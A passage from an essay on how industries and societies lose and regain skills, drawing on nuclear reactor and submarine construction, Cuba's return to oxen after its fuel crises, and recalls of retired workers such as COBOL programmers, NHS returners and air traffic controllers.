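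The United States never completely stopped building submarines, though it ordered very few in the 1990s. Since 2011 the Navy has generally bought two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but in 2025 the yards were completing only about 1.2. They would need to complete about 2.3 a year to replace the boats the United States has promised to sell to Australia. The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, was due in October 2027, but in 2024 the Navy expected it to be 12 to 16 months late.

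Money has not solved the problem so far. In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the Navy and the Defense Department had spent more than $5.8 billion over ten years to support shipbuilders and their suppliers, but had not fully established whether the spending was working. Keeping workers is as much a problem as training them, because the yards have to expand while experienced workers retire and many recruits leave within a year for easier jobs with similar pay.

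### How organisations forget

The learning curve assumes that a yard keeps the benefit of every ship it has built. Economists allow for organisational forgetting by letting that experience fade:

experience next month = (1 − d) × experience now + new output

Here *d* is the share of experience that the yard loses each month. Suppose a yard has the experience of 64 ships, stops work for 24 months, and loses 5% a month. It keeps 0.95^24, or about 29%, of its experience, equivalent to about 19 ships. If labour falls by 20% with each doubling of experience, its next ship takes about 390,000 hours, instead of about 262,000 without the loss.

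Under the formula, slow production also limits how much experience a yard can accumulate, because experience stops growing once the monthly loss equals the monthly output. If 5% of experience is lost each month, a yard that builds four ships a month can accumulate the experience of at most 80 ships, and a yard that builds one a month at most 20. The slower yard's labour per ship would stay above 380,000 hours however long it kept building. An industry that builds one reactor every fifteen years would accumulate almost no experience.

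After the two-year halt, the yard that builds four ships a month would take about 26 months to regain experience equivalent to building 64 ships. Reaching that level from nothing would have taken about 31 months, so its savings are only about 17%, compared with the 50% or more that psychologists have found in individuals. The figure is low partly because the formula assumes that lost experience doesn't help the yard relearn. A real yard might relearn faster by using its old drawings and remaining staff.

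Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated the rate of forgetting in a 1990 study of the yards that built Liberty ships. Lanier Benkard did the same in 2000 for Lockheed's TriStar airliner, and Peter Thompson studied the Liberty ships again in 2007.

| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | about 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
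| Benkard | TriStar airliners | about 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | about 4–6% | 48–61% | 23–38% |

Two of the studies cover the same ships, so much of the disagreement must come from their data and statistical methods. Estimates of forgetting, like estimates of learning, depend on whether the researcher allows for new equipment and changes in the product. Lockheed's forgetting also had causes particular to the company, which cut production sharply in the 1970s. When it laid people off, union seniority rules moved many of the remaining workers into unfamiliar jobs.

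None of these studies covered a gap as long as the nuclear industry's. Over 16 years, even a loss of 4% a month would leave less than 0.1% of the original experience. The literal figure is too pessimistic, because EDF still had engineers, records and working plants. But the formula fits the broad pattern at Flamanville, where the builders behaved in many ways like beginners.

### How much of the delay was lost skill?

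Flamanville's original schedule makes the delay look worse than it was. EDF planned to finish the reactor in 54 months, but it took 197, about twelve years longer. An experienced industry had taken 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading for Chooz B1, the first reactor in the previous French series, and 98 months for Civaux 2, the last. Flamanville took about four and a half to eight years longer than those reactors.

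EDF also tried to divide the extra cost by cause, using the 2015 estimate. Folz gives separate percentages for contracts and engineering, and the last column below combines them approximately.

| Cause | Contracts | Engineering | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More materials and extra work | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Consequences of delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind difficulties | 38% | 9% | 31% |

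Folz calls the division imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. It has no category for lost skill, which probably contributed to all four categories, especially the last two. Regulation accounts for only about a seventh of the extra cost, though its effect may be larger. New French rules for nuclear pressure equipment took years to settle, and manufacturers had to keep making parts while they argued with the regulator about how to prove the parts were safe.

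The best test of lost skill is at Taishan in southern China, where two EPRs took 102 and 108 months to reach fuel loading. China had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years and had plenty of qualified welders, but Taishan was still about five years late and 60% over budget, so even an experienced industry found the EPR difficult. Flamanville took nearly eight years longer than the first Taishan reactor. That difference is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by inexperience, because Taishan also had other advantages. It started later and could learn from the mistakes in Finland and France, it had more space, and its management team worked on site from the beginning.

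South Korea has also built reactors without a long break. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that South Korean construction costs had fallen over several decades, while costs in France and the United States had risen. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. South Korea still had difficulties with a new design, despite building continuously. Shin Kori 1, of an established type, took less than five years from first concrete to commercial operation. Shin Kori 3, the first of a larger model, took about eight, partly because its builders had to replace cables whose test certificates had been forged.

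Comparing the first and second reactors on one site is useful because the design, regulator and country stay the same. EDF says it is building the second Hinkley Point reactor 20–30% faster than the first, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*. A manager quoted in *Hinkley C second reactor being built 20%-30% faster* (Morby, 2024) attributed the gain to better ways of doing the same job. Contractors were also using a new welding method that was four times as fast. Vogtle's third reactor took 21 weeks from its first chain reaction to commercial operation and its fourth took 11, a comparison that does not depend on a builder's claims.

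Regulators learn from repetition too. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation carried out a single readiness inspection for the installation of Hinkley's second reactor vessel and found no shortfalls, according to its *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026).

These gains suggest that people relearn fairly quickly once they have the same work to do again, but in this industry one repetition takes years. EDF's *Strong operational performance, positive cash flow, reducing net financial debt* records that Sizewell C, a planned copy of Hinkley Point C, paid the Hinkley project £1.6 billion for its expertise and the benefits of building a series. It also reports that installing pipes, cables and equipment has delayed Hinkley's first reactor by another year.

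Repetition has not helped everywhere. Folz thought that skills at the French factory at Saint-Marcel had deteriorated badly during years with too little work. The factory has reported more manufacturing faults in the reactor vessels for Sizewell C than in those for Hinkley Point C, according to *More issues reported during manufacture of Sizewell C’s reactor vessels than Hinkley* (Pashby, 2026). Stricter reporting could explain some of the increase, but it is still not safe to assume that each copy will be better than the one before.

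Uncertain orders discourage firms from relearning skills. Some of Flamanville's suppliers thought it was not worth hiring people or buying equipment to meet EDF's demands because they saw no prospect of further contracts. France now plans at least six new reactors, for which the industry would need to recruit about 100,000 people by 2033. The Cour des comptes warned in 2025 that suppliers still did not know how the programme would be financed or how many reactors EDF would build.

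Knowledge gained on one project may not reach the next. Areva started at Olkiluoto more than two years before EDF started at Flamanville, and the two companies set up a joint engineering firm partly to share lessons, but Folz found that few lessons reached Flamanville. Areva and EDF were competing for customers abroad, and Areva moved many of its engineers to Finland. An intact sector is useful only if its members are willing and able to teach others.

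### Operating a reactor is easier to relearn than building one

Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. When Tohoku Electric restarted the Onagawa 2 reactor in October 2024, around 40% of its operators had never run a working reactor, according to press reports. Those operators had trained on simulators and visited other power stations. The company shut the reactor down again within a week because of a problem with a measuring device, restarted it ten days later, and had it in commercial operation by the end of December.

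The operators had a finished plant, written procedures, experienced colleagues and simulators on which they could practise the same emergency many times a day. Most of the 13-year gap was spent meeting new safety rules, strengthening the plant and winning local consent. The length of the shutdown is therefore far too high an estimate of how long operators need to relearn their job.

### Would an emergency have made a difference?

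None of these countries was desperate for the reactors or submarines it was building. EDF had no immediate need for more capacity in the early 2000s and wanted Flamanville partly to maintain the industry's skills. Vogtle's customers had electricity from other plants. Britain could keep its older submarines in service. On this view, recovery has been slow mostly because the pressure was weak, and a government that really needed the skill would order in quantity, pay whatever it cost and accept more risk.

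The bad pipe welds at Flamanville give some idea of how much time accepting more risk might save. Eight of them were where pipes passed through the reactor's containment wall, and were very hard to reach. EDF first proposed to show that they were safe as they were, and then to repair them after the reactor had started. ASN refused. In July 2018 EDF had expected to load fuel at the end of 2019, but by October 2019 it had put this off until the end of 2022. Most of that three-year delay came from ASN's decision to insist on the original standard. In an energy emergency, a government might have let the reactor run with the welds unrepaired, a form of degraded operation with a small chance of a very serious accident.

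Industries that are already growing and have recent experience can build quickly when the need is urgent and orders are large. After the 1973 oil shock, France committed to nuclear power and connected more than fifty reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1993. The US Navy commissioned 41 ballistic missile submarines between 1959 and 1967, at the height of its nuclear competition with the Soviet Union. Neither programme shows how fast an industry can recover after twenty idle years.

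Pressure can also make an inexperienced organisation slower. Folz describes managers at Flamanville who, under strain from their superiors and the press, refused for a long time to admit how late they were. They kept changing the schedule and told contractors to install equipment wherever they could, which risked disorganising the site. EDF had also started building before it had finished the design, partly because it feared that Areva's Finnish contract would settle the reactor's details without EDF's involvement. Each early attempt to save time created work that had to be redone, as at the American shell factory in Texas.

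Weak pressure is a less convincing explanation for the slow recovery of American submarine building. Both parties in Congress regard China's navy as a serious threat and have voted billions of dollars for the yards, yet output remains well below target. The government has not taken wartime measures, such as directing workers and materials to the yards, which would probably help. But new welders would still need years of supervised work to become experts.

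In an emergency, a determined government could quickly place orders, settle the financing and simplify approvals, which together account for many of the lost years. But it could do little to shorten the time it takes to build a first reactor and discover the mistakes in it. Taishan took more than eight years, even with experienced builders.

Much of the work that people now delegate to AI has a shorter cycle. A programmer can test a correction within minutes, so she could make and fix hundreds of mistakes in the time it takes to forge and inspect one reactor vessel. She would probably relearn more like the Onagawa operators did, if she had working equipment and someone who could tell good code from bad. The nuclear record is a closer guide to work whose errors stay hidden for years, such as designing a bridge or judging a new drug's long-term safety.

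## What happened when Cuba lost its fuel and machinery?

Finland and France could wait for their reactors, but Cuba had to keep feeding almost 11 million people when it lost most of its imported oil in the early 1990s and went back to ploughing with oxen. It is going back to oxen again in 2026 because the United States has blocked its oil supplies since January. Few other cases come as close to a whole society being forced to return to older methods.

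### A mechanised country without fuel

In the 1980s Cuban farms used more fertiliser per hectare than American ones and nearly as many tractors, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices. The Soviet Union supplied the oil, chemicals and machinery in exchange for sugar, on terms that favoured Cuba. The state held 78% of the arable land in 1989, according to SourceWatch's *Organic Agriculture in Cuba During the Special Period*. Rosset (1999), in *Agricultura alternativa durante la crisis cubana*, puts imports at almost 60% of the calories Cubans ate.

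Oil imports fell from 13 million tons a year to 4 million by 1993, according to *Havana*, a 2016 article on cycling in the capital. Most homes had no electricity for 12 hours a day, and the number of buses running in Havana dropped from 1,500 to 300 in three years. Rosset reports that imports of farm supplies fell by 80%, while food imports and the oil supply for farming both halved. The loss of food imports alone would have removed nearly 30% of Cubans' calories. By 1994, farm output had also fallen by 54%, according to SourceWatch, with sugar and tobacco among the worst affected.

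The decline took several years. *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden* (Franco, Bilal and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a slow process in which people continued to go to work and school.

### Bringing back the oxen

Cuba had 500,000 oxen in 1960 but only 163,000 in 1990, after three decades of using Soviet tractors. By the late 1990s it had 380,000, and the oxen had replaced 40,000 tractors. These figures come from the historian David Edgerton, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007).

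The government set up a breeding programme, but a calf needs about three years before it can do heavy work, so breeding cannot have helped much until the middle of the decade. Farmers also had to learn to use oxen, and many learned from older farmers, according to Farm Radio International's *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen*. Tractors had dominated for only about thirty years, so many people who had worked with oxen as young adults were still alive.

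Engineers at the state institute for farm mechanisation designed a new range of ox-drawn implements. Three of its staff, Suárez, Ríos and Sotto (2005), explain in *El tractor y la tracción animal* that the skill of working with oxen had survived unevenly. Tobacco growers had always worked mainly with oxen, and farmers in many regions had kept up the tradition. But where tractors had always predominated, bringing oxen back even on a small scale was still difficult about fifteen years after the crisis began.

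Suárez and colleagues also compared how much work people, oxen and tractors could do:

| | By hand | Pair of oxen | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per hectare | 100 | 25 | 2–3 |
| Working hours per day | 5 | 5 | 8–16 |
| Hectares per day | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3–7 |

At these rates, the 217,000 oxen that Cuba added in the 1990s, working in pairs, could have worked about 22,000 hectares a day, and the 40,000 tractors at least 120,000. The extra oxen therefore replaced less than a fifth of the tractors' capacity, although the tractors could use that capacity only when they had fuel.

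Going back to oxen also meant changing the size of farms and who ran them. Suárez and colleagues found that oxen could compete with tractors on cost only up to about 25 hectares, and the state farms were far larger. In 1993 the government turned most of the state farms into cooperatives and gave other state land to small farmers.

### Bicycles and vegetable gardens

According to Mozer's *Cuba Maintains Bike Priority*, Cuba had no tradition of mass cycling, so the country was adopting a new habit rather than recovering an old one. Cubans took up cycling much faster than the country rebuilt its herd of oxen. The government began importing Chinese bicycle parts in 1990 and told five factories to prepare for production. A year later about 500,000 Cubans had bicycles, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Mozer estimates that the country acquired two million between 1991 and 1997, about three-quarters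 of them imported.

Repairs and roads did not keep up with the growth in cycling. *Havana* describes streets with almost no lighting, full of cyclists who knew little about traffic laws. *Bicycles Losing Ground* (Grogg, 2001) reports that traffic accidents killed 158 cyclists in the first nine months of 2000. By then Cuba had about three million bicycles, but many stood idle because their owners could not get parts or because buses had become more frequent. People nicknamed the heavy Chinese "Forever" bicycles "Fornever", and most had cycled only because they had to.

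People in the cities also planted vegetable gardens, which needed neither tractors nor oxen. Vegetables provide vitamins but few calories, so the gardens could improve the diet but not replace the imported staples.

### What the crisis did to people's health

Surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, a city on the south coast, found that the average person's daily intake fell 36%, from 2,899 calories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993. The figures appear in *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*, a review of research on heart disease. People were also walking and cycling more. Franco and colleagues found that adults in Cienfuegos lost an average of 5.5 kg between 1991 and 1995, and that both thin and fat people lost weight.

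Between 1996 and 2002, the death rate from diabetes fell by half, the rate from coronary heart disease by about a third, and the rate from all causes by 10.5%. Diabetes became more common as people regained weight, and its death rate rose by 49% from 2002 to 2010. The study compares trends across a population, so it cannot prove that weight loss saved lives. Cigarette purchases also fell, from 1,934 per person in 1990 to 1,196 in 1997, which may explain part of the drop in death rates.

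The overall death rate hardly changed between 1980 and 1996, so the worst years did not bring mass deaths. But *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of allergies in Cuban children, notes that tuberculosis became more common during the crisis and that more people died of infectious and parasitic diseases.

The clearest damage was an epidemic of neuropathy, a nerve disease that impaired people's sight or caused numbness and weakness in their limbs. *Cuban epidemic neuropathy*, a review by the Havana researchers González-Quevedo, Santiesteban Freixas and Figaredo Curiel (2026), reports that it had affected more than 50,000 people by January 1994. The review attributes the disease mainly to a poor diet, especially a lack of B vitamins, which left people more vulnerable to toxins such as those in tobacco and home-made alcohol. Doctors recognised the first cases in late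 1991 in Pinar del Río, a tobacco-growing province. Tobacco growers had never stopped using oxen, but knowing how to plough with them did not protect the province from a food shortage.

The government only began giving vitamins to the whole population in May 1993, about a year and a half after the first cases. New cases fell sharply from June. Part of the delay came from a dispute about the cause. Doctors had evidence in 1992 that it was nutritional, but some officials paid more attention to the theory that a virus was responsible. In April 1993 the government dismissed Héctor Terry, the vice minister whose team had documented the evidence about diet. González-Quevedo and colleagues suggest that a virus was a politically easier explanation than hunger. About 95% of treated patients recovered within a year, but those who waited more than four months for treatment had a poor outlook.

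### Success or failure?

Rosset and other supporters of organic farming regard Cuba as proof that a country can replace imported chemicals and machinery with local knowledge. *Cuba*, published by the American Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, calls the country "a successful case study of sustainable agriculture". It says that before the crisis small farmers held only 20% of the farmland but grew more than 40% of the food produced in Cuba. Much of the state's land grew sugar for export, so the comparison overstates how productive small farmers were relative to state farms. But it does show that people who depended less on heavy machinery already supplied much of Cuba's food.

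Critics say Cuba never learned to feed itself. *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012) quotes Dennis Avery of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who mocked the "heroic ox teams" and cited a Cuban official's admission that 84% of the country's food was imported. Tamayo's *In Cuba, agriculture is going back to basics* (2009) gives a figure of at least 60%. These percentages may measure different things, such as calories or the contents of the state ration, so they do not show a trend, but they suggest that Cuba relied on imported food about as much in the 2000s as it had before the crisis.

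The critics are right about self-sufficiency. Franco and colleagues found that food available per person returned to its earlier level by 2002, but the economy had been growing again since 1996, so imports must account for some of that recovery. Supporters have a better case on survival. Cuba lost about two-thirds of its oil and a third of its food, but its schools, workplaces and health service kept running. Its people lived much worse for most of a decade, even though they still had some imported oil and about half their former food imports. Anyone who argues that a society could live without AI can cite Cuba as evidence that people can survive a reversion, but not that they would soon live as well as before.

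### Were the animals and skills kept?

By 2009 Cuba had 265,120 oxen "ready to work", according to an agricultural expert Tamayo quotes. That is 30% fewer than Edgerton's figure for the late 1990s, though Edgerton may have counted animals not yet trained. About ten years after the first revival, the government had to rebuild part of it. It wanted more oxen to save fuel, and opened new centres in the province of Villa Clara to train over 3,000 ox teams. The expert said that drivers, trainers and blacksmiths also needed better pay.

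The government was also lending 1.7 million acres of unused state land to 82,000 people, or about eight hectares each, a size well suited to oxen. Raúl Castro told the legislature to "forget about tractors and fuels" for these plots. José Alvarez, an economist at the University of Florida, thought the real problem was the state's control over what farmers planted and what prices they received, which more oxen would not change.

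A fuel shortage in 2019 again exposed the lack of draught animals. The western district of Los Palacios had 780 pairs of oxen, too few for its needs, according to Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019). Canela, in *Looking for Cuba's lost agriculture*, cites a report in the state newspaper Granma of a national shortage of more than 59,000 animals.

### The blockade of 2026

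In January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela, one of Cuba's main oil suppliers, and threatened tariffs on any country that sold Cuba oil. Cuba then went three months without a fuel shipment, according to the Associated Press article *US energy blockade leaves Cuban farmers struggling to feed a nation* (2026). Cuba's oil supply had also fallen in the 1990s, but gradually and never to zero.

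In late April the Associated Press visited Las Minas, a town in Havana province with 65 farmers and 18 oxen. At the rates that Suárez and colleagues measured, the 18 oxen together could work about 1.8 hectares a day, less than one tractor could. One of the farmers, Eduardo Obiols Sobredo, rents oxen when they are available. Clearing his land used to take 15 minutes with machinery and now takes at least three days.

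Officials are promoting buffaloes, horses, windmills and solar pumps as well as oxen, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026). In the same article, the head of the state's agricultural business group said that rice production had fallen from 304,000 tonnes in 2018 to 111,000 in 2025, before the blockade. Cuban farming was already failing, partly because of earlier shortages of fuel and supplies, and probably also because of the state controls that Alvarez criticised. In June the government announced that it would lift price controls and let farmers cultivate larger areas, according to The Star's *Between bullocks and the blockade*.

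Transport has shrunk even more than in the 1990s. Cuba's transport minister told Reuters in October that he expected passenger trips on public transport to fall by 75% in 2026, and that daily buses from Havana to the provinces had dropped from 419 to 11. According to Reuters' *Cuba’s public transport plunges to all-time low amid US fuel blockade* (2026), people are hitchhiking, sharing cars and buying electric vehicles, of which Cuba now has 150,000, twice as many as in 2025. They have not gone back to bicycles on the scale of the 1990s. Many of the replacements for lost fuel are therefore newer technologies that depend on imports and an unreliable electricity supply.

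### What is missing this time

Lack of skill does not seem to be the main obstacle. Obiols Sobredo rents the oxen together with their handlers, so Las Minas still has people who can work with them. The eastern province of Las Tunas had about 15,000 working oxen in October, according to Tiempo21's *Bloqueo estadounidense obstaculiza producción de alimentos* (2026), though farmers used them only on small plots where the soil was not too hard. On an eight-hectare farm west of Havana, oxen pull the plough while the owner's government-awarded tractor sits in a shed, The Star reports. Nobody appears to have tested whether today's drivers work as well as those of the 1990s, but farmers complain about things other than the drivers' skill.

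Fuel is the most common complaint. In Holguín, in the east, tobacco companies planned to plant 468 hectares for the 2026–27 season but had received enough diesel to prepare only 44, according to 14ymedio's *La falta de combustible obliga a los tabacaleros holguineros a volver* (2026). The growers had started using oxen, but those in one traditional tobacco district had seedlings ready and were still waiting for fuel to prepare the land.

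Farmers also lack supplies that oxen cannot replace. Tiempo21, a local Cuban outlet that blames the American blockade, lists shortages of fertiliser, seed, pesticides, veterinary medicines and even machetes and the files to sharpen them. The Star describes farmers planting less because they have no fertiliser, seed or power for their irrigation pumps. Obiols Sobredo has a solar irrigation system but needs petrol to set it up, and Holguín's tobacco company has 720 solar panels in storage because the company lacks other parts.

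The supply of workers is harder to judge. Some people have moved into farming, including a truck driver in Las Minas who lost his job for lack of petrol and now clears land with a machete for $4 a day. But one person working by hand covers only a quarter as much ground as a pair of oxen. Some farmers also want to leave. *Los guajiros cubanos intentan vender tierras a precio de remate* (14ymedio, July 2026) reported that dozens of people were advertising their farms for sale.

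Peralta (2026) reports in *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* that the blockade and the blackouts were continuing in mid-November, though the United States had become almost the only source of Cuba's oil and was negotiating with the government. Cubans who remember the 1990s told The Star and the Associated Press that conditions were now worse.

Peralta also visited Havana's Institute of Nephrology, which had performed dozens of kidney transplants during the Covid pandemic. As of November, it had performed none in 2026 because it had no medicines or supplies. Its doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to do the operation within a year. But several nurses have left and trainees have no transplants to learn from, so if the shortage lasted long enough, the hospital would lose its skill too.

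## Can retirees and surge workforces fill the gap?

Nurses who leave a hospital still know how to nurse, so recalling them should be quicker than training new ones. A few retirees who remembered the paper system helped Norsk Hydro after its cyberattack. Larger recalls have had mixed results, and the number of volunteers has been a poor predictor of how many end up working.

### Programmers for a forty-year-old system

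As businesses closed in March 2020 because of Covid-19, weekly unemployment claims in New Jersey rose from about 9,000 to 116,000 and then to 206,000, according to Government Technology's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders*. The state processed them on mainframe computers programmed in COBOL, a business language launched in 1960. On 4 April Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, as Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* describes. Connecticut and three other states were already recruiting COBOL programmers together, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey Pleas for COBOL Coders for 40-Year-Old Mainframes Amid Coronavirus Crunch*, which put the going rate at $55 to $85 an hour.

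Experienced COBOL programmers did exist. One firm that places them told AARP, the American association for older people, that it had collected 350 résumés in recent years and that its website was now busy with people wanting to help. U.S. Digital Response, a volunteer group, had no COBOL programmers at first, IEEE Spectrum reported, but it helped New Jersey build an online application form for them. There seems to be no public count of how many volunteers then worked on the state's code, or for how long, so the episode is evidence that people were willing to help but doesn't show what they achieved.

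Many of the likely volunteers were over 60 and therefore at greater risk from the virus (bdpatoday, 2020), so they could help safely only if the state let them work from home. The Open Mainframe Project, which promotes mainframe software, said the code was reliable but hard to change fast enough to match new benefit rules. Even someone who knows COBOL has to learn how a particular state's program works before they can change it safely. The historian Mar Hicks later argued that the failures in New Jersey came mainly from the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java, a newer language. If Hicks is right, the state needed Java programmers more than the COBOL programmers the governor asked for.

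### Engineers for an old missile

Raytheon, an American arms maker, needed people who had built the Stinger, a missile that soldiers fire at aircraft from the shoulder. The United States sent nearly 2,000 Stingers to Ukraine, and in May 2022 the Army ordered 1,700 more. According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), the company brought back retired engineers in their 70s to teach new employees how to assemble the missile. Raytheon did not say how many came back. Wes Kremer, who ran the business, expected the first missiles to come off the line in about 30 months, largely because Raytheon had to set up the factory and train its staff. The Pentagon expected deliveries in 2026.

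The retirees' knowledge was still useful because the product had hardly changed. Workers had to fit the nose cone by hand, as they had forty years earlier, because automating the job would have required redesigning the missile's seeker and recertifying the weapon. Raytheon also recovered the old test equipment from warehouses. But some electronic parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign circuit cards, and retirees who remembered the original cards could do little to speed up the redesign.

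Raytheon had lost less than Kremer implied by saying the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years. In April 2022 the company was still making some Stingers for a foreign customer, according to Janes (2022). Another firm had made the missile's motors for more than 30 years, according to L3Harris (2024). The U.S. Army's *Stinger upgrade to increase service life, capabilities* describes a plan for an ammunition plant to take apart and refurbish about 2,000 of the missiles by 2016. The retirees were therefore adding to a skill that had shrunk but not disappeared, and nobody has shown how much longer the restart would have taken without them.

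### Nurses and doctors in the pandemic

Britain's health service, the NHS, kept much better records of its recall. In March 2020 it launched Bringing Back Staff, a programme for people who had recently left a health profession, and emergency legislation let regulators put them on temporary registers. The figures below for all professions come from NHS England's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Those for nurses come from an NHS England review, *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020), and run to early July 2020.

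| Stage | All professions, England | Former nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | no single figure | 73,000 (UK) |
| Came forward | 47,000 | 14,251 (UK), of whom 11,834 in England |
| Passed checks or counted as ready for work | 14,311 | 3,490 |
| Employed through the programme | 4,098 | 1,007 |

About one in eleven people who expressed interest got a front-line job, and 1,256 of those jobs were in the later vaccination campaign. Returners provided about 250,000 hours of care. Across 4,098 people, that averages 61 hours each, or less than two weeks of full-time work. Some nurses went directly to a local hospital instead of through the programme, so the table understates how many returned.

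Official announcements could make the recall look more successful than it was. In July 2020 the government told Parliament that 8,755 former clinicians had been "deployed" to acute services and 2,140 employed, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. In the nursing review's data, "deployed" meant only that an employer had received the person's details.

Checks took up much of the time when the nurses were most needed. Capita, an outsourcing company, processed their applications, and on average 26.5 days passed between a nurse completing its survey and a hospital or other employer receiving her details. By then the first wave of infections had begun to recede. The survey also didn't record skills properly, so nobody could prioritise nurses with intensive-care experience, and local managers had to interview applicants again.

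Many volunteers could work only a few hours a week or could not work face to face for health reasons, and hospitals found it hard to fit them into shifts. All returners had to complete training before a placement, whatever their qualifications. Some who came through a separate agency scheme gave up because colleagues did not know they were returning from a break and expected them to manage a full patient load. National officials told the reviewers that hospitals had needed fewer returners than forecast. Local nursing directors disagreed and said they would have hired more returners if they had known more about them.

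The doctors' regulator, the GMC, built a very large register by including doctors unless they opted out. It gave temporary registration to 34,837 doctors in March and April 2020, but the government told Parliament that it did not know how many had worked, according to Parallel Parliament's *Doctors* (2021). Pulse reported that only a quarter of 3,745 re-registered family doctors surveyed in late 2020 had worked or received an offer. One doctor it interviewed said quite a number had not felt able to work again.

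People with a recent link to an employer were much more useful. NHS Professionals, which supplies temporary staff, booked 134,458 shifts for 4,866 people whom a hospital had already approved, typically because they used to work there. That was about 28 shifts each, compared with about six each for 3,001 people whom no hospital knew. In calmer times, 44% of the nurses who retired in the year to June 2022 were back at work within twelve months, according to Medical Xpress (2023). They had just left and could choose part-time hours, so the low yield of 2020 does not mean that retired nurses are generally unwilling or unable to work.

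Hospitals filled most of the gap with their existing staff. Eleven nursing directors told the reviewers that they had moved up to a quarter of their staff, which supplied more than 75% of the extra nurses in Covid areas. They could do this because hospitals had cancelled so much other care. About 23,000 nursing students also took paid placements, though most started after the April peak. When the NHS asked again in January 2021, only about 5,000 students took placements, partly because fewer were near the end of their courses at that time of year. Inducting them took six to eight weeks.

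Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, concluded in March 2026 that new recruits and returning retirees had not given the country enough critical-care staff, according to the BMA's *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*.

### Replacing America's air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers began an illegal strike. Two days later President Reagan dismissed the 11,345 who had refused to return, roughly 70% of the workforce. The FAA kept the system open with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers. Fewer than 6,000 people were covering for about 16,000. With these staff working long weeks and the FAA limiting flights at the busiest airports, airlines were soon flying about three-quarters of their normal schedule.

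This workforce took over the fastest of the four emergency workforces. The FAA had been planning for a strike since the previous year, the radar and radios were working, and nobody had to trace former staff or check their records. Most of the replacements were still doing the job or supervising it. Even so, not all of them could work at any facility, because a controller qualifies for a particular tower or block of airspace and has to learn its routes and procedures before handling traffic alone.

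The FAA first said it would need about two years to restore normal staffing, but it took closer to ten. Roughly four in ten recruits failed the screening course at the agency's academy in Oklahoma City. Those who passed needed another two or three years of supervised work to qualify at a busy site, and experienced controllers had to supervise them while also keeping aircraft apart. In 1986 Congress's auditor reported that the FAA still had fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

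The country still had thousands of experienced controllers throughout this period, but the government had banned them from returning. President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993, and the FAA eventually rehired fewer than 1,000. The ten-year recovery therefore overstates how long a country would need if it used everyone it had. Growing air traffic also lengthened the recovery by raising the number of controllers the FAA needed. But the case shows how slowly a workforce recovers through new recruits alone, even with an academy, working equipment and a steady budget.

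### Doing, teaching and diagnosing

A recalled expert can do the work, teach it, or diagnose rare faults that newer staff have never seen. The 2020 recalls were mostly meant to bring retirees back to do the work, the role in which they have the most disadvantages. They need a licence, current knowledge and enough stamina for a normal shift, and each one adds only one worker. The evidence supports using retirees this way as a stopgap, if they left recently and return to a familiar workplace. The 1981 supervisors met those conditions better than most of the nurses did.

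Raytheon's restart is the best evidence for recalling retirees as teachers. An engineer in his 70s may not want to spend years on a production line, but he can show a class how to assemble a seeker, and each person he trains can then do the work or teach others. Using retirees this way also reduces the training burden on current staff, which slowed the FAA when its working controllers had to train recruits as well. The agency has since relied heavily on retired controllers as classroom and simulator instructors. The benefit of using retirees as teachers is still partly inferred, because Raytheon has published no comparison with a plant that had no retirees to call on.

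Diagnosis should be the least demanding task for retirees, since an experienced one might recognise a fault within an hour by telephone, without risking infection. In April 2020, IBM and the Linux Foundation's mainframe project set up a forum where veteran COBOL programmers gave free advice, along with a list of people available for work and a course for beginners, according to TechTarget. Nobody appears to have published how many faults the advisers solved. The consultants who traced the Finnish accounting firm's missing allocations show that a few outside experts can find errors that regular staff cannot, but those consultants were still working in the field. How well a retiree can diagnose a fault depends on how closely the failed system matches the one she remembers.

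All three uses become harder with time away. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates British paramedics, physiotherapists and others, normally requires no updating from people out of practice for less than two years, 30 days of updating after two to five years, and 60 days after a longer absence. When it opened its temporary register in 2020, it admitted former members only if they had left within the previous three years. HCPC's *Maintaining the Temporary Register* explains this limit as a decision about risk. The updating periods are short compared with the training they restore, which fits the evidence on savings, but they are regulators' judgements, not measurements of how long people take to relearn.

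### Keeping people in reserve

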